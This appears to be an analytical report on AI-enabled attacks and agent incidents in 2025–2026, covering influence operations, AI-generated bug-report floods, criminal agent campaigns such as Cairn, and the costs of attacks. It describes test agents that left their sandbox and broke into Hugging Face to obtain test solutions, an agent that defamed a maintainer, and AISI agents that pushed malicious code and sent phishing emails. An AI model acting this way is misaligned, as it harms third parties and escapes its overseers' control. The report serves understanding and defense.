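The three operations with the highest ratings used a radio station, established publications or a staffed organization. AI made their content cheaper to produce, but they still needed these older ways of reaching people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) made a similar point in February, comparing scams and influence operations that all used AI-generated content but had very different results.

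Two other OpenAI cases from 2026 fit this pattern. In June, OpenAI reported on accounts, probably Chinese, that posted comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices and gained no meaningful audience. In August, it described an elaborate Russian front institute that also seemed to reach relatively few people.

Anthropic says it often detects operations while people are still building them, and it stopped several before they could find an audience. Low ratings therefore partly reflect early detection. The companies also rate their own cases, so a rating of two may not mean the same thing at both.

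### What a flood of messages costs

A flood of messages harms an organization because staff must spend time sorting them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a false report of a security flaw takes five minutes to write with a chatbot and an hour for an expert to disprove. Someone who spends eight hours writing these reports creates 96 hours of work, which would take the expert more than two weeks. If one in 20 of the reports the organization receives is real, the expert spends 20 hours checking reports for every real flaw found. Deleting all the reports unread would save that time, but the organization would miss the real flaws.

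The visibility that Herley counted against mass attacks helps less here, because staff can see the flood and still have to read it.

The project behind curl, widely used free software for transferring data, had this problem with its bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. According to LWN, a news site about free software, curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough, and curl ended the bounty in January 2026. In terms of the earlier formula, curl could not make reports harder to send (raise C), so it removed the possible reward (V).

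Stenberg blamed the people submitting the reports more than AI. According to a Swedish news report quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, he knew of more than 100 good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. People sent the bad ones hoping to be paid, and some may have believed what the chatbot told them. They acted out of carelessness or greed, not to disable the project. An attacker who wanted to exhaust the maintainers could send identical reports, and the maintainers couldn't tell the difference from the text alone. Some hostile messages have no person behind them, as a software maintainer learned in 2026 when an agent attacked his reputation.

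Companies can also pay bug bounties to real intruders. Anthropic's September report describes an extortionist who claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies they had broken into.

A flood of public comments also makes public opinion harder to judge. In June 2025, the air-quality regulator for much of Southern California considered a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. More than 20,000 comments against the plan came through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation republished by Government Technology. Reading them at one minute each would take about 333 hours. The regulator's board rejected the plan by seven votes to five, so a single changed vote would have produced a tie. But board members had other reasons to consider, and nobody has shown that the comments decided the result.

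The purpose of this flood is clearer than in curl's case. A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign, and Canary Media reports that the consultant had ties to industry. Organizing people to write to a regulator is ordinary lobbying, but sending comments in the names of people who never agreed to them would be deception, and environmental and health advocates have asked officials to investigate whether that happened. CiviClick's advertising does not make clear whether the AI wrote whole messages or only varied the wording, and there is no evidence that an agent ran the campaign.

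### The argument about swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in January 2026, warns of a more autonomous kind of influence campaign. It argues that language models can increase the volume of propaganda without making it less believable. Many agents working together can also join online communities, imitate how people behave there and coordinate what they say. A single operator could then make it seem that many people had independently reached the same opinion. People often judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to think, so this false consensus might change real opinions even if no single post became popular.

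A swarm in this sense is a group of AI-controlled personas with lasting identities and memories. They pursue a shared goal in different voices, adapt to people's responses and need little supervision.

Providers have documented several of these features separately. The MEK-linked agent had long-term memory and adapted its replies in live conversations. The French agency's websites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, with a different tone for each audience. The commercial service from 2025 let a model decide how its personas reacted to real users. The dating apps showed that thousands of personas can talk to strangers without supervision.

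In each of these cases, one operator or one piece of software coordinated the personas centrally, which made the networks easier to trace. Anthropic connected the French agency's 70 sites through their shared hosting and single operator account. Influence campaigns in which agents divide up the work among themselves and infiltrate a community without central instructions remain speculative.

The claim that such a campaign would threaten democracy is also unproven. The weak results so far count against it, because cheaply produced content rarely found an audience without an established outlet. But the ratings measure how far content spreads, whereas a swarm could work by convincing a few hundred members of one community that most of the others agree. Providers would struggle to detect that effect. Anthropic notes that it can't see what happens in an operation after the content goes live.

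## February to October 2026: harm from agents that no attacker had sent

The fraud, phishing and propaganda of 2025 and 2026 were deliberate, but in 2026 agents also caused harm that their operators said they had never asked for. One agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. Others broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test at OpenAI, and a Claude model tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a British government test. All three incidents looked hostile to the people affected.

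### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Matplotlib is free software for drawing charts, maintained partly by volunteers. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change meant to make it faster. Willison (2026) thought that the change was clearly AI-generated and that the account ran on OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own computers. Scott Shambaugh, one of the maintainers, rejected the change because Matplotlib requires a person to be involved in new code contributions and he had set this task aside for beginners to learn on.

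The agent, which went by the name MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post of about 1,100 words that accused Shambaugh of prejudice and "gatekeeping" and included invented facts. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. Ars Technica made things worse by publishing an article about the dispute that attributed fabricated, AI-generated quotes to him. It later withdrew the article.

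Shambaugh could not tell at first whether someone had ordered the attack, and he had no way to find the agent's owner. The account's public activity continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours in. Shambaugh took this as good evidence that an agent was running by itself at the time. But the record can't show whether its operator sent it a message during those eight hours, and one short message would have been enough to order the attack.

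The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. They called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. They claimed they had given it very little guidance, usually telling it to answer comments without asking first, and denied ordering the post or reading it before it appeared. Afterwards they told the agent only to "act more professional", and they did not explain why they left it running for another six days.

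The operator also published the file that set the agent's personality. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God", and instructions in it were to have strong opinions and not back down, but none were to harm anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines were added. Even an honest operator might therefore be unable to tell how far their own instructions had caused the attack.

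Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the post without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person wrote it while pretending to be an agent. The last possibility cannot be dismissed, because 404 Media noted that people had recently been posing as AI agents on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. These odds are a well-informed victim's judgment and rest partly on the word of someone nobody can identify. The operator had switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent did, which would have made it hard for a provider to determine from its own logs which of the three had happened.

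### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and datasets. On July 16, 2026, it announced that an intruder had broken into part of its internal systems and moved through them over a weekend. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring had detected the intrusion. Its staff then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 actions, after commercial models refused to help.

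Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but wrongly assumed that an attacker had sent it. It compared the case to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting, and could not tell whether the supposed attacker had got past a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model. It reported the incident to law enforcement. It came close to the truth when it observed that the agents seemed to run on software made for security research. But that would not have ruled out a criminal or a spy, since GTG-1002 had also used widely available security tools.

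On July 21 OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym, and had deliberately reduced their tendency to refuse such work. The agents left the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions and broke in to get them. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and a smaller part came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

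OpenAI's later technical report gives a likely reason the agents looked for the answers elsewhere. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones the agents discussed with one another on an improvised message board.

The report also shows how long it took the company to recognize what its agents were doing.

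| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged suspicious activity in the research network. Staff linked it to the test but saw no need to stop the run. |
| July 5 | OpenAI found that an internal system had been compromised and took it offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents reached the public internet. |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face. |
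| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. |
| July 19 | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate its test, with no known link to Hugging Face. |
| July 20 | The two companies compared evidence and found the connection. |
| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its part publicly. |

On July 17, OpenAI approached Hugging Face as a possible fellow victim. If anyone had asked OpenAI that day whether it was responsible, it would probably have sincerely said no. An operator's sincere denial is weak evidence if the operator does not know what its agents have done. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

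Matching details linked the agents to the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and its investigators had found the same account and the name of an OpenAI server. The server name alone would have been weak evidence, since it could also have meant that the intruder had broken into OpenAI.

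The agents also used accounts at four other services, one to relay traffic and another to store data, and worked from an unsecured application that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal. An investigator who followed the traffic might first have suspected the owners of the accounts and the application, who had nothing to do with the attack.

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets at Hugging Face and gained administrator-level access to some of its computing systems. They took production credentials, four private code repositories and some private data, including a file from a user's account. They also altered one private repository, but the change never reached a release. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, public datasets or published software.

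This account is better supported than most in this field because the victim's records matched the operator's. OpenAI also let three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, spend a total of six days at the company studying the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on the message board. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, accepted that there had been "no malicious intent" by OpenAI.

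### The British test

A week after OpenAI's announcement, a similar incident occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On July 28 its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) traced the data to agents in a hacking test. The institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 test runs, according to Willison. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, including Claude Mythos 5, and from OpenAI.

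In the most serious case, an agent offered malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, according to Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026). An agent also sent phishing emails to real developers, according to The Record. The maintainer refused the code, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI also searched about 40,000 older test transcripts for similar behavior it might have missed.

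Unlike OpenAI, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had also turned off the safeguards against hacking and had not told the models to leave real people alone. Cyber Daily quotes AISI as saying it was not clear that such instructions were needed for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend.

AISI had also set up the tasks incorrectly, leaving them without an apparent solution, and thought this had pushed the agents toward more extreme methods. This resembles the unsolved tasks at OpenAI, but it can't fully explain the agents' behavior. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reports that an agent sometimes chose the harmful route straight away, even when it had instructions for solving the task as intended.

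Another possible excuse was that the model had thought everything was fictional. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that in August AISI did not know how far this was true. In an October study of why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack, AISI classed the conduct as an alignment failure.

Anthropic initially responded in August that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely. It also planned its own assessment of how the model had behaved in the test.

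A misunderstanding is a more plausible explanation for three other cases that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these cases to a configuration error in an outside company's test environment, which had connected the models to the internet. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. METR agreed to investigate these cases independently.

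### What a victim can observe

Much of what these agents left behind would fit a deliberate attack. The table compares them with hostile operations from 2025 and 2026.

| Sign | In hostile operations | Where no attacker was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | GTG-2002 used them to move through victims' networks | The agents did the same at Hugging Face |
| Speed | ShinyHunters affiliates took full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | The agents went from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access in several systems in under 13 hours |
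| Many failures | Most commands by the ransomware hackers' Cursor agent failed at first | Most of about 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed |
| False identities | North Korean workers used them to get jobs | Mythos 5 used them to press a maintainer |
| Other people's accounts | The activist GTG-50029 used stolen access to AI models | OpenAI's agents used accounts at four other services |
| Demand for money | GTG-2002 sent ransom notes, but spies usually send none | None reported |
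| Destruction | GTG-2002 copied data instead of locking files | The agents at Hugging Face only simulated destructive commands |

SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly argues that the techniques in the Hugging Face case were not new, although the speed and autonomy were.

A ransom demand would have been the clearest sign of a criminal, but it usually comes after the theft. A victim who has not received one can't rule out a spy or a criminal who plans to sell the data. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira says in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and ran every destructive cloud command as a simulation. An intruder who wanted to stay hidden would also avoid breaking things, so this restraint doesn't rule one out.

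The stolen data is a better clue. The agents sought solutions to a hacking test, which few criminals could sell. But along the way they also took passwords and source code, which almost any intruder would want, so Hugging Face had to prepare for the worst case.

The maintainer in the British case had even less information to judge by. In 2024 developers discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Accounts that were probably fake had pressed its maintainer to accept more help, and the helper who gained his trust later added the backdoor. To a maintainer, malicious code supported by insistent strangers looks much the same whether a spy agency or a badly designed test is responsible.

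In all three cases, the evidence about intent had to come from the operator. OpenAI and AISI had detailed records of their tests. The matplotlib operator offered an explanation and a personality file, both of which could be false. A victim's logs can show what an intruder did, and sometimes that the intruder was an agent, but they rarely show what a person intended.

This doubt makes little difference to the first response. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced credentials and rebuilt machines before it knew where the agents had come from, and it would have had to do the same if a criminal had sent them. The doubt matters more afterwards, when the organization must decide whether to expect another attack and what to tell the police, and when a court may have to consider intent.

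### An innocent explanation for real attackers

There is no good evidence that anyone behind these incidents was an adversary, although the matplotlib operator's role remains uncertain. But the incidents make it easier to believe someone who is caught and then says that an agent went beyond its instructions. That claim would have sounded far-fetched before 2026, but the person could now point to a leading AI company and a government institute that had to say the same.

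How convincing this excuse would be depends on who gives it. OpenAI had an obvious reason to run hacking agents, kept records and let outsiders examine them. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it also found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions of its commercial products. An ordinary customer who blamed such a product for a similar break-in would therefore be less convincing. The excuse would be more believable from a security firm or research group that already runs hacking agents, or from a front company set up to look like one.

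A hobbyist could also use it to cause smaller harms. The agent MJ Rathbun ran on freely available software, and Shambaugh found no sign that its operator had used the usual methods of bypassing a model's safeguards.

Blaming an agent's mistake would not help extortionists much, because a ransom note shows intent. Records can also undermine the excuse, as in the break-ins at 14 companies, where the captured logs include the attacker's questions about how to make money from the stolen data. An unidentified attacker doesn't need an excuse, so it would be most useful to someone who has been identified but makes no demands of the victim, such as a spy, a saboteur or a person with a grudge.

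In the published accounts of the attacks described so far, no attacker blamed a runaway agent, so deliberate use of that excuse is still speculative. In the closest documented cases, GTG-2002 and GTG-1002 falsely told Claude that they were doing security testing, but neither is known to have tried that story on an investigator.

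## September to November 2026: campaigns left to run unattended

Nobody sent or directed the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. In the autumn of 2026, however, investigators found criminals who had deliberately sent agents after real organizations and then left them to work unattended. Most of the known targets were websites, and the documented part of the agents' work usually ended once they had a way in.

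### A campaign finished in six hours

Google Threat Intelligence Group described an unusually fast attack on September 8. According to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*, attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud resource and then to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials, all in less than six hours. The six hours include preparation, which most reported attack times leave out. According to Anthropic, preparation was the hardest part of the GTG-1002 campaign.

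A person can still supervise a fast attack. In the same report, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets (Riley, 2026, *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*), so it seems not to have counted the six-hour campaign as fully autonomous. Six hours leaves plenty of time for a person to check an agent's work and approve the next step.

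### 25 companies and 600,000 payment cards

Also in September, Gambit Security reported a campaign in which agents helped criminals break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records. The 600,000 figure comes from a Reuters story reprinted in Claims Journal as *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026). That is an average of at least 24,000 records per company, though a few large victims may account for most of them.

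This campaign went further than most agent attacks because the criminals stole something they could sell. They still had to find buyers, and the published totals don't include any earnings or show how much of the theft the agents did without help.

*Brukte KI til å angripe 100 selskaper* (Knudsen, 2026) reported on October 6 that someone had used AI to attack 100 companies automatically and that, according to Gambit, the attacks were still going on. This may be the same campaign. If so, and if both counts cover the same period, about one attack in four succeeded.

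Gambit had recovered the attacker's staging server, a machine that holds an intruder's tools and stolen data. The tools included Cairn, free software for coordinating AI agents. That detail led another researcher to a larger campaign.

### The Cairn campaign

Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, knew that tools like Cairn often have a web-based control panel and that users often forget to protect it. From about October 2, he searched the internet for open panels. *Inside Cairn* (Fagerland, 2026) reports that he found more than 20 that were probably in criminal use. He could use the panels to watch the attacks as they happened.

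In Cairn, each target is a project with a starting point and a goal. The agents record every fact they discover on a shared board, decide what to try next and continue until they reach the goal or stop. Each agent can build on what others have learned, which helps with tasks too long for one session. The operator can add hints to the board but doesn't have to. Cairn's developer, known as le1xia0, has said that it was not designed for hacking attacks, and security testers use it too. Fagerland also found some of the testers' work on open panels, which put their clients at risk.

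All the criminal users seemed to be after money. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three separate attackers. One stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to get agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange.

The most active was a Chinese-speaking operator who began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on September 25. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes the operator as one hacker. NorForge more cautiously treats 14 of the panels as one cluster of activity, which may have involved several people.

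The operator's instructions described the preferred methods in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. At that rate, 100 would take 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. The campaign had been running for about three weeks, so on average about five of the successful break-ins must have been in progress at any moment, alongside the attempts that failed.

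Fagerland was impressed by some of the agents' work. In one case they found no weakness in a large company's main website, so they looked for the company's other systems. They found one with a subtle flaw and, after hours of trial and error, reported that they had broken in. Fagerland told Reuters that this was "not script kiddie stuff", meaning it was beyond an unskilled attacker who only runs other people's tools. In the firewall campaign of early 2026, by contrast, attackers moved on to an easier target when their plan failed.

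Fagerland concluded that agents could now carry out complex intrusions from start to finish without human intervention. The records support this for most of the campaign. The operator had even automated giving Cairn new targets, and nobody could have closely supervised more than 1,100 projects across 14 panels in three weeks. But the operator could have added hints to a few projects, perhaps the most valuable ones, so the records don't prove that every break-in ran unattended.

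For this operator, "start to finish" meant only as far as lasting access to a shop's website or payment system. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports*, describes the likely next step as skimming, or copying customers' card details as they pay. Of the five stages of an intrusion, the agents completed the second and sometimes part of the third. Someone had already chosen which shops to attack, and making money from the access was still to come.

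### What the victims said

NorForge didn't name the victims, but Reuters identified some of them by examining the operator's Cairn activity. They included the farm equipment maker Deere, the appliance company SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins.

Deere told Reuters that it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and had "no indication that sensitive information was accessed". SharkNinja said it had contained the threat, which had affected only a separate product support site. Cummins was looking into a report that attackers might have hit a website run by one of its vendors. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins, and the other companies on the list did not reply.

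These answers confirm that the campaign reached real companies, but they cover only a small part of the total. NorForge checked some of the other cases directly and found the intruder's access tools still on the sites, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026). The rest of the count depends on the agents' own records of success. Some of these may be false, since GTG-1002's agent had invented passwords and discoveries. But an agent can test whether it has access to a website, so a claim of access is easier to check than a judgment about a document's value.

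Reuters could not determine how much data the intruder took, and nobody else outside the operation knows. Deere said it had found no sign of access to sensitive information, but it could have missed such access if its logs were incomplete. The operator may also have taken very little by then, since the apparent plan was to collect card details later.

The open panels put the victims at further risk because they displayed the weaknesses the agents had found, along with hundreds of passwords and access keys. Radar Digital reports that an automated check classed 11% of these secrets as valid. Anyone who found a panel could have used them, including criminals unconnected to the operator. Some panels were still online when NorForge published its findings on October 19.

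### What a $50 breach makes worthwhile

Fagerland estimated that the campaign had used about $5,000 worth of model access. That is a little over $4 for each of the 1,200 attempts. About 8% of the attempts succeeded, so each breach cost about $50.

This is the first such estimate published from a real campaign, and it can be compared with the University of Illinois's 2024 test of a GPT-4 agent.

| | Test websites, 2024 | Real websites, 2026 |
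|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $4.19 | About $4 |
| Success rate | 42.7% | About 8% |
| Model cost per success | $9.81 | About $50 |
| Time | Ten minutes per attempt | About 23 hours per success |

An attempt cost about the same in 2026 as before, but it involved much more work on much harder targets. Every test website contained a flaw for the agent to find, whereas some of the shops the Cairn agents targeted may not have had a usable flaw.

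The estimate is uncertain because NorForge could not see how much the agents had used their models. According to Radar Digital, NorForge assumed a cost of about $5 per project, including failures, and a success rate of about 10%. These rounded figures also give $50 per success, but they do not independently confirm the estimate because both calculations start from the same guess about model use.

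Even the choice of models is partly inferred. Reuters reported that the operator had apparently used both the Chinese company DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Claude Code. Fadda (2026), in *Dentro Cairn*, explains that NorForge relied on the names the operator had given the agents to infer the models, and that one name suggests a DeepSeek model running inside software compatible with Claude Code. In that case, Anthropic's models may have done none of the work, and Anthropic would have had little chance to notice the campaign.

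Suppose the estimate is right. By the formula from the first section, an attack pays when p × V > C, so with a success rate of 8.3% and a cost of $4.17 per attempt, V must be more than about $50. In that section's invented example, where a skilled person did the research, a company had to be worth at least $50,000 to the attacker. Almost any shop that takes card payments would be worth $50. If a criminal could sell stolen card details for $10 each, another invented price, five customers' cards would bring in that much.

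Criminals have stolen cards from small online shops for years by using one flaw in popular shop software against thousands of sites at once, so Cross goes too far in writing that such prices make smaller shops financially viable targets for the first time. The newer possibility is that an attacker can spend a day looking for whatever weakness a particular small shop has. This is the combination of depth and breadth that Carlini and colleagues predicted in 2025. Running unusual software protects a shop less if an agent will study that software for $4.

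The operator also had an easy way to avoid worthless targets. The task list contained only sites that software had already confirmed were working shops with a fair number of visitors. A working checkout is a fairly good outward sign of a site's value to a card thief, and software can look for it. Herley thought such signs were hard to find.

But the $50 covers only the models. The operator also needed servers for 14 panels, software to select shops and feed them to Cairn, and time to set everything up. Most of these costs don't grow much with the number of victims. If the preparation took $20,000 worth of skilled work, it would add $200 per breach in a campaign of 100 breaches, but only $20 per breach in a campaign of 1,000. A large campaign can therefore be profitable with preparation costs that would make a small one lose money.

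Much of the cost of turning access into money, by contrast, may recur with every victim. Someone has to put skimming software on the site, keep it hidden, collect the card details and sell them. If that took $300 worth of work per shop, the threshold would rise from $50 to $350 and the models would be a minor expense. At about five new breaches a day, a lone criminal might not keep up, and some victims would find and remove the intruder before any cards were stolen. Herley's bottleneck would then limit how many shops lost money, however many the agents entered.

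Some breaches may also have been worth nothing. A product support site like SharkNinja's has no card payments to skim. If half the breaches were of this kind, each useful one cost $100. But even if the estimate were ten times too low, a breach would cost only $500, so for the smallest shops these corrections matter less than whether criminals can cheaply profit from a shop once they are inside.

### Turning software fixes into attacks

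On November 16, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a system it called exploit_agent, which was on another exposed staging server with data from victims. Google did not name the Russian-speaking attackers behind it or link them to a state.

When a vendor publishes a software fix, the change can reveal the flaw it repairs, and organizations that haven't installed the fix remain vulnerable. Attackers have long studied fixes for this reason, but the work took skill and time. According to Riley, exploit_agent continuously watched popular website software for fixes. When it identified a likely flaw, it prepared an attack and launched it automatically.

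In 2024, researchers tested a GPT-4 agent on published flaws and found it of little use without a description of the flaw. Exploit_agent apparently worked out the flaw from its fix. Google expects attackers to find this more efficient than searching for zero-days, because a fix narrows the search to the code that just changed.

The stolen data indicated that the attackers were most interested in French websites in media, entertainment and education. The published accounts describe the attackers' method but don't name the victims or give their number, so the scale is unclear. The server also held tools for guessing passwords, keeping access to a website and deleting rival intruders' access tools. The deletion tools suggest that several attackers were reaching the same sites. If cheap agents make that common, each attacker will get less from each victim, and some targets that now look profitable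 will no longer be.

Fully automatic attack tools also give up stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, according to Google, as reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026). An agent that tries many things fills the victim's logs with failures, which a monitoring team can notice. This helps a large company more than a small publisher or school that has nobody reading its logs. Google presented the noise as a feature of the current tools, so later ones may be quieter.

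Two other cases from the same months show how little time defenders have after a flaw is published. In late August, attackers exploited two zero-days in PaperCut's print management servers. Within a day of the flaws' disclosure, researchers had used language models to produce working attacks. Four days after disclosure, a campaign began that hit hundreds of organizations. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, believes the attackers used language models to prepare the campaign, and found that they took control of one network's central administrator account within minutes.

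In the other case, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of an October 21 fix for two flaws in the programming language PHP. According to Otto, most did not work and were probably AI-generated. Publishing a program that fails takes its author almost no effort, but defenders have to test it to find out whether it works. Curl's maintainers faced a similar problem with a flood of false reports. Exploit_agent's operator avoids part of this problem because the agent tries its attacks on real websites, and the results show which ones work.

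### Partly automated intrusions

Most of the other agent attacks reported in these months involved more human direction. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers use free security-testing frameworks to automate particular steps of an intrusion. One attacker used Cairn against an organization in the US aerospace sector. Another used a customized version of PentAGI to look for weaknesses in a wide range of Asian organizations between late August and early October. Scanning is an early step and doesn't establish that any of those organizations was breached.

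In NorForge's research, Fagerland found no obvious signs of state-sponsored activity in the criminal panels, but he assumed that state hackers would know how to secure a dashboard. The aerospace case may have been state-sponsored, since aerospace companies are common targets for spies, but Google's description does not establish who was responsible. Google also reported that a group linked to China was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage.

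A Google report from May, covered by The Hacker News (2026), described an earlier step in this direction. A suspected China-aligned attacker had used two agent tools, Hexstrike AI and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a large East Asian cybersecurity platform. The tools looked for weaknesses with "minimal human oversight", so they were not fully unattended. By October, South Korea and Japan had suffered a series of widely reported hacks that Claims Journal describes as attributed to criminals using AI, which can mean anything from taking a chatbot's advice to leaving an agent unattended.

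### Which attack was the first

In November 2025, Anthropic described GTG-1002 as the first documented attack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. A year later, Google said attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". In its headline, CyberScoop restated this as the first fully automated cyberattack.

The claims don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's allows for people who approve important steps and Google's does not. But Google's claim covers only finding and exploiting a flaw, whereas GTG-1002's agent also moved through networks and sorted stolen data. The server behind exploit_agent held tools for later stages, but it is unclear whether an agent or a person ran them.

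Two other cases also have a claim. Cisco Talos described the Hephaestus toolkit in August 2026, and NorForge published its account of the Cairn campaign four weeks before Google's announcement.

| Case and date of report | What people did during the attack | What the AI completed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Approved the main steps | Most of the work from break-in to sorting data | Anthropic's own records, with no technical traces published and no victims named |
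| Hephaestus, August 2026 | Nothing in the stages up to lasting access | Research, break-in and lasting access | Records that attackers had left exposed, studied by Cisco Talos |
| Cairn campaign, October 2026 | Probably nothing in most projects, but could add hints | Break-in and lasting access | Open panels that NorForge and Reuters both examined, and several victims' confirmations |
| Exploit_agent, November 2026 | Nothing, according to Google | Finding a flaw from its fix and exploiting it | An exposed server with victims' data, examined by Google, with no victims named |

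Google's "first" is best understood as the first case Google had seen. In September, a month after Talos described Hephaestus, Google reported that it knew of no fully autonomous pipeline in use against real targets. The companies may define autonomy differently, or Google may have been unconvinced by what it knew of other cases. The published accounts don't date exploit_agent's first attack, so it is unclear whether it came before or after the start of the Cairn campaign on September 25.

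The Cairn campaign has the strongest public evidence. Two organizations separately examined the attacker's records, and companies with no stake in promoting an AI product or a security service confirmed some of the break-ins. Google's evidence may be just as good, but outsiders have only its description. Anthropic could see what its model did most directly, but it published the least evidence that others could check.

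None of the four is a documented case of an agent that chose its victims, broke in, took something valuable and turned it into money without help. Gambit's September case ended in a large theft of card data, but the published totals don't show how much of the work people did.

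## What the figures for 2025 and 2026 show about scale and speed

Single cases show what attackers can do with agents, but finding out whether agents are causing more attacks on organizations, or faster ones, requires aggregate figures. Security companies publish many, and most got worse in 2025 and 2026. But these figures measure the number of attackers who use AI, the number of software flaws or the time between two events, and agents are only one of several possible reasons for each change.

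### Attacks by people who use AI

The security company CrowdStrike found that attacks in which the attacker used AI rose 89% in 2025, according to ASIS International's *Attackers Increasingly Use AI To Target Trust, CrowdStrike Finds* (2026). The uses included creating fake personas, getting past security software and looking for weaknesses. An attacker who only asked a chatbot for a false career history could therefore count the same as one who left an agent to break into a company.

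The figure also doesn't show that attacks became more common overall. Suppose there were 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and attackers used AI in 100 of them in the first year and 189 in the second. Attacks using AI would have risen 89% while the total stayed the same.

Counts of attacks using AI are also becoming less informative, because the category may now cover all attacks. In September 2026, John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said one could assume that all threat actors were using AI in some capacity, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

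CrowdStrike also counted more than 90 organizations whose own AI tools attackers had abused to generate malicious commands and steal data. This figure is more useful because it is a count of victims, but it is small compared with the 700 organizations potentially affected by the theft of Drift's access tokens.

### Exploited zero-days

Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days exploited by attackers in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives Google's totals as 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023, so the 2025 total of 90 was not unusual. Eleven per month from January to July plus 22 in August puts the 2026 total at about 99 by the end of August, almost equal to the full-year record.

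August on its own is weaker evidence. A monthly count of 11 would rarely double by chance if zero-days were independent of one another, but they often come in groups. For example, the two PaperCut flaws that attackers exploited late that month were in the same company's product.

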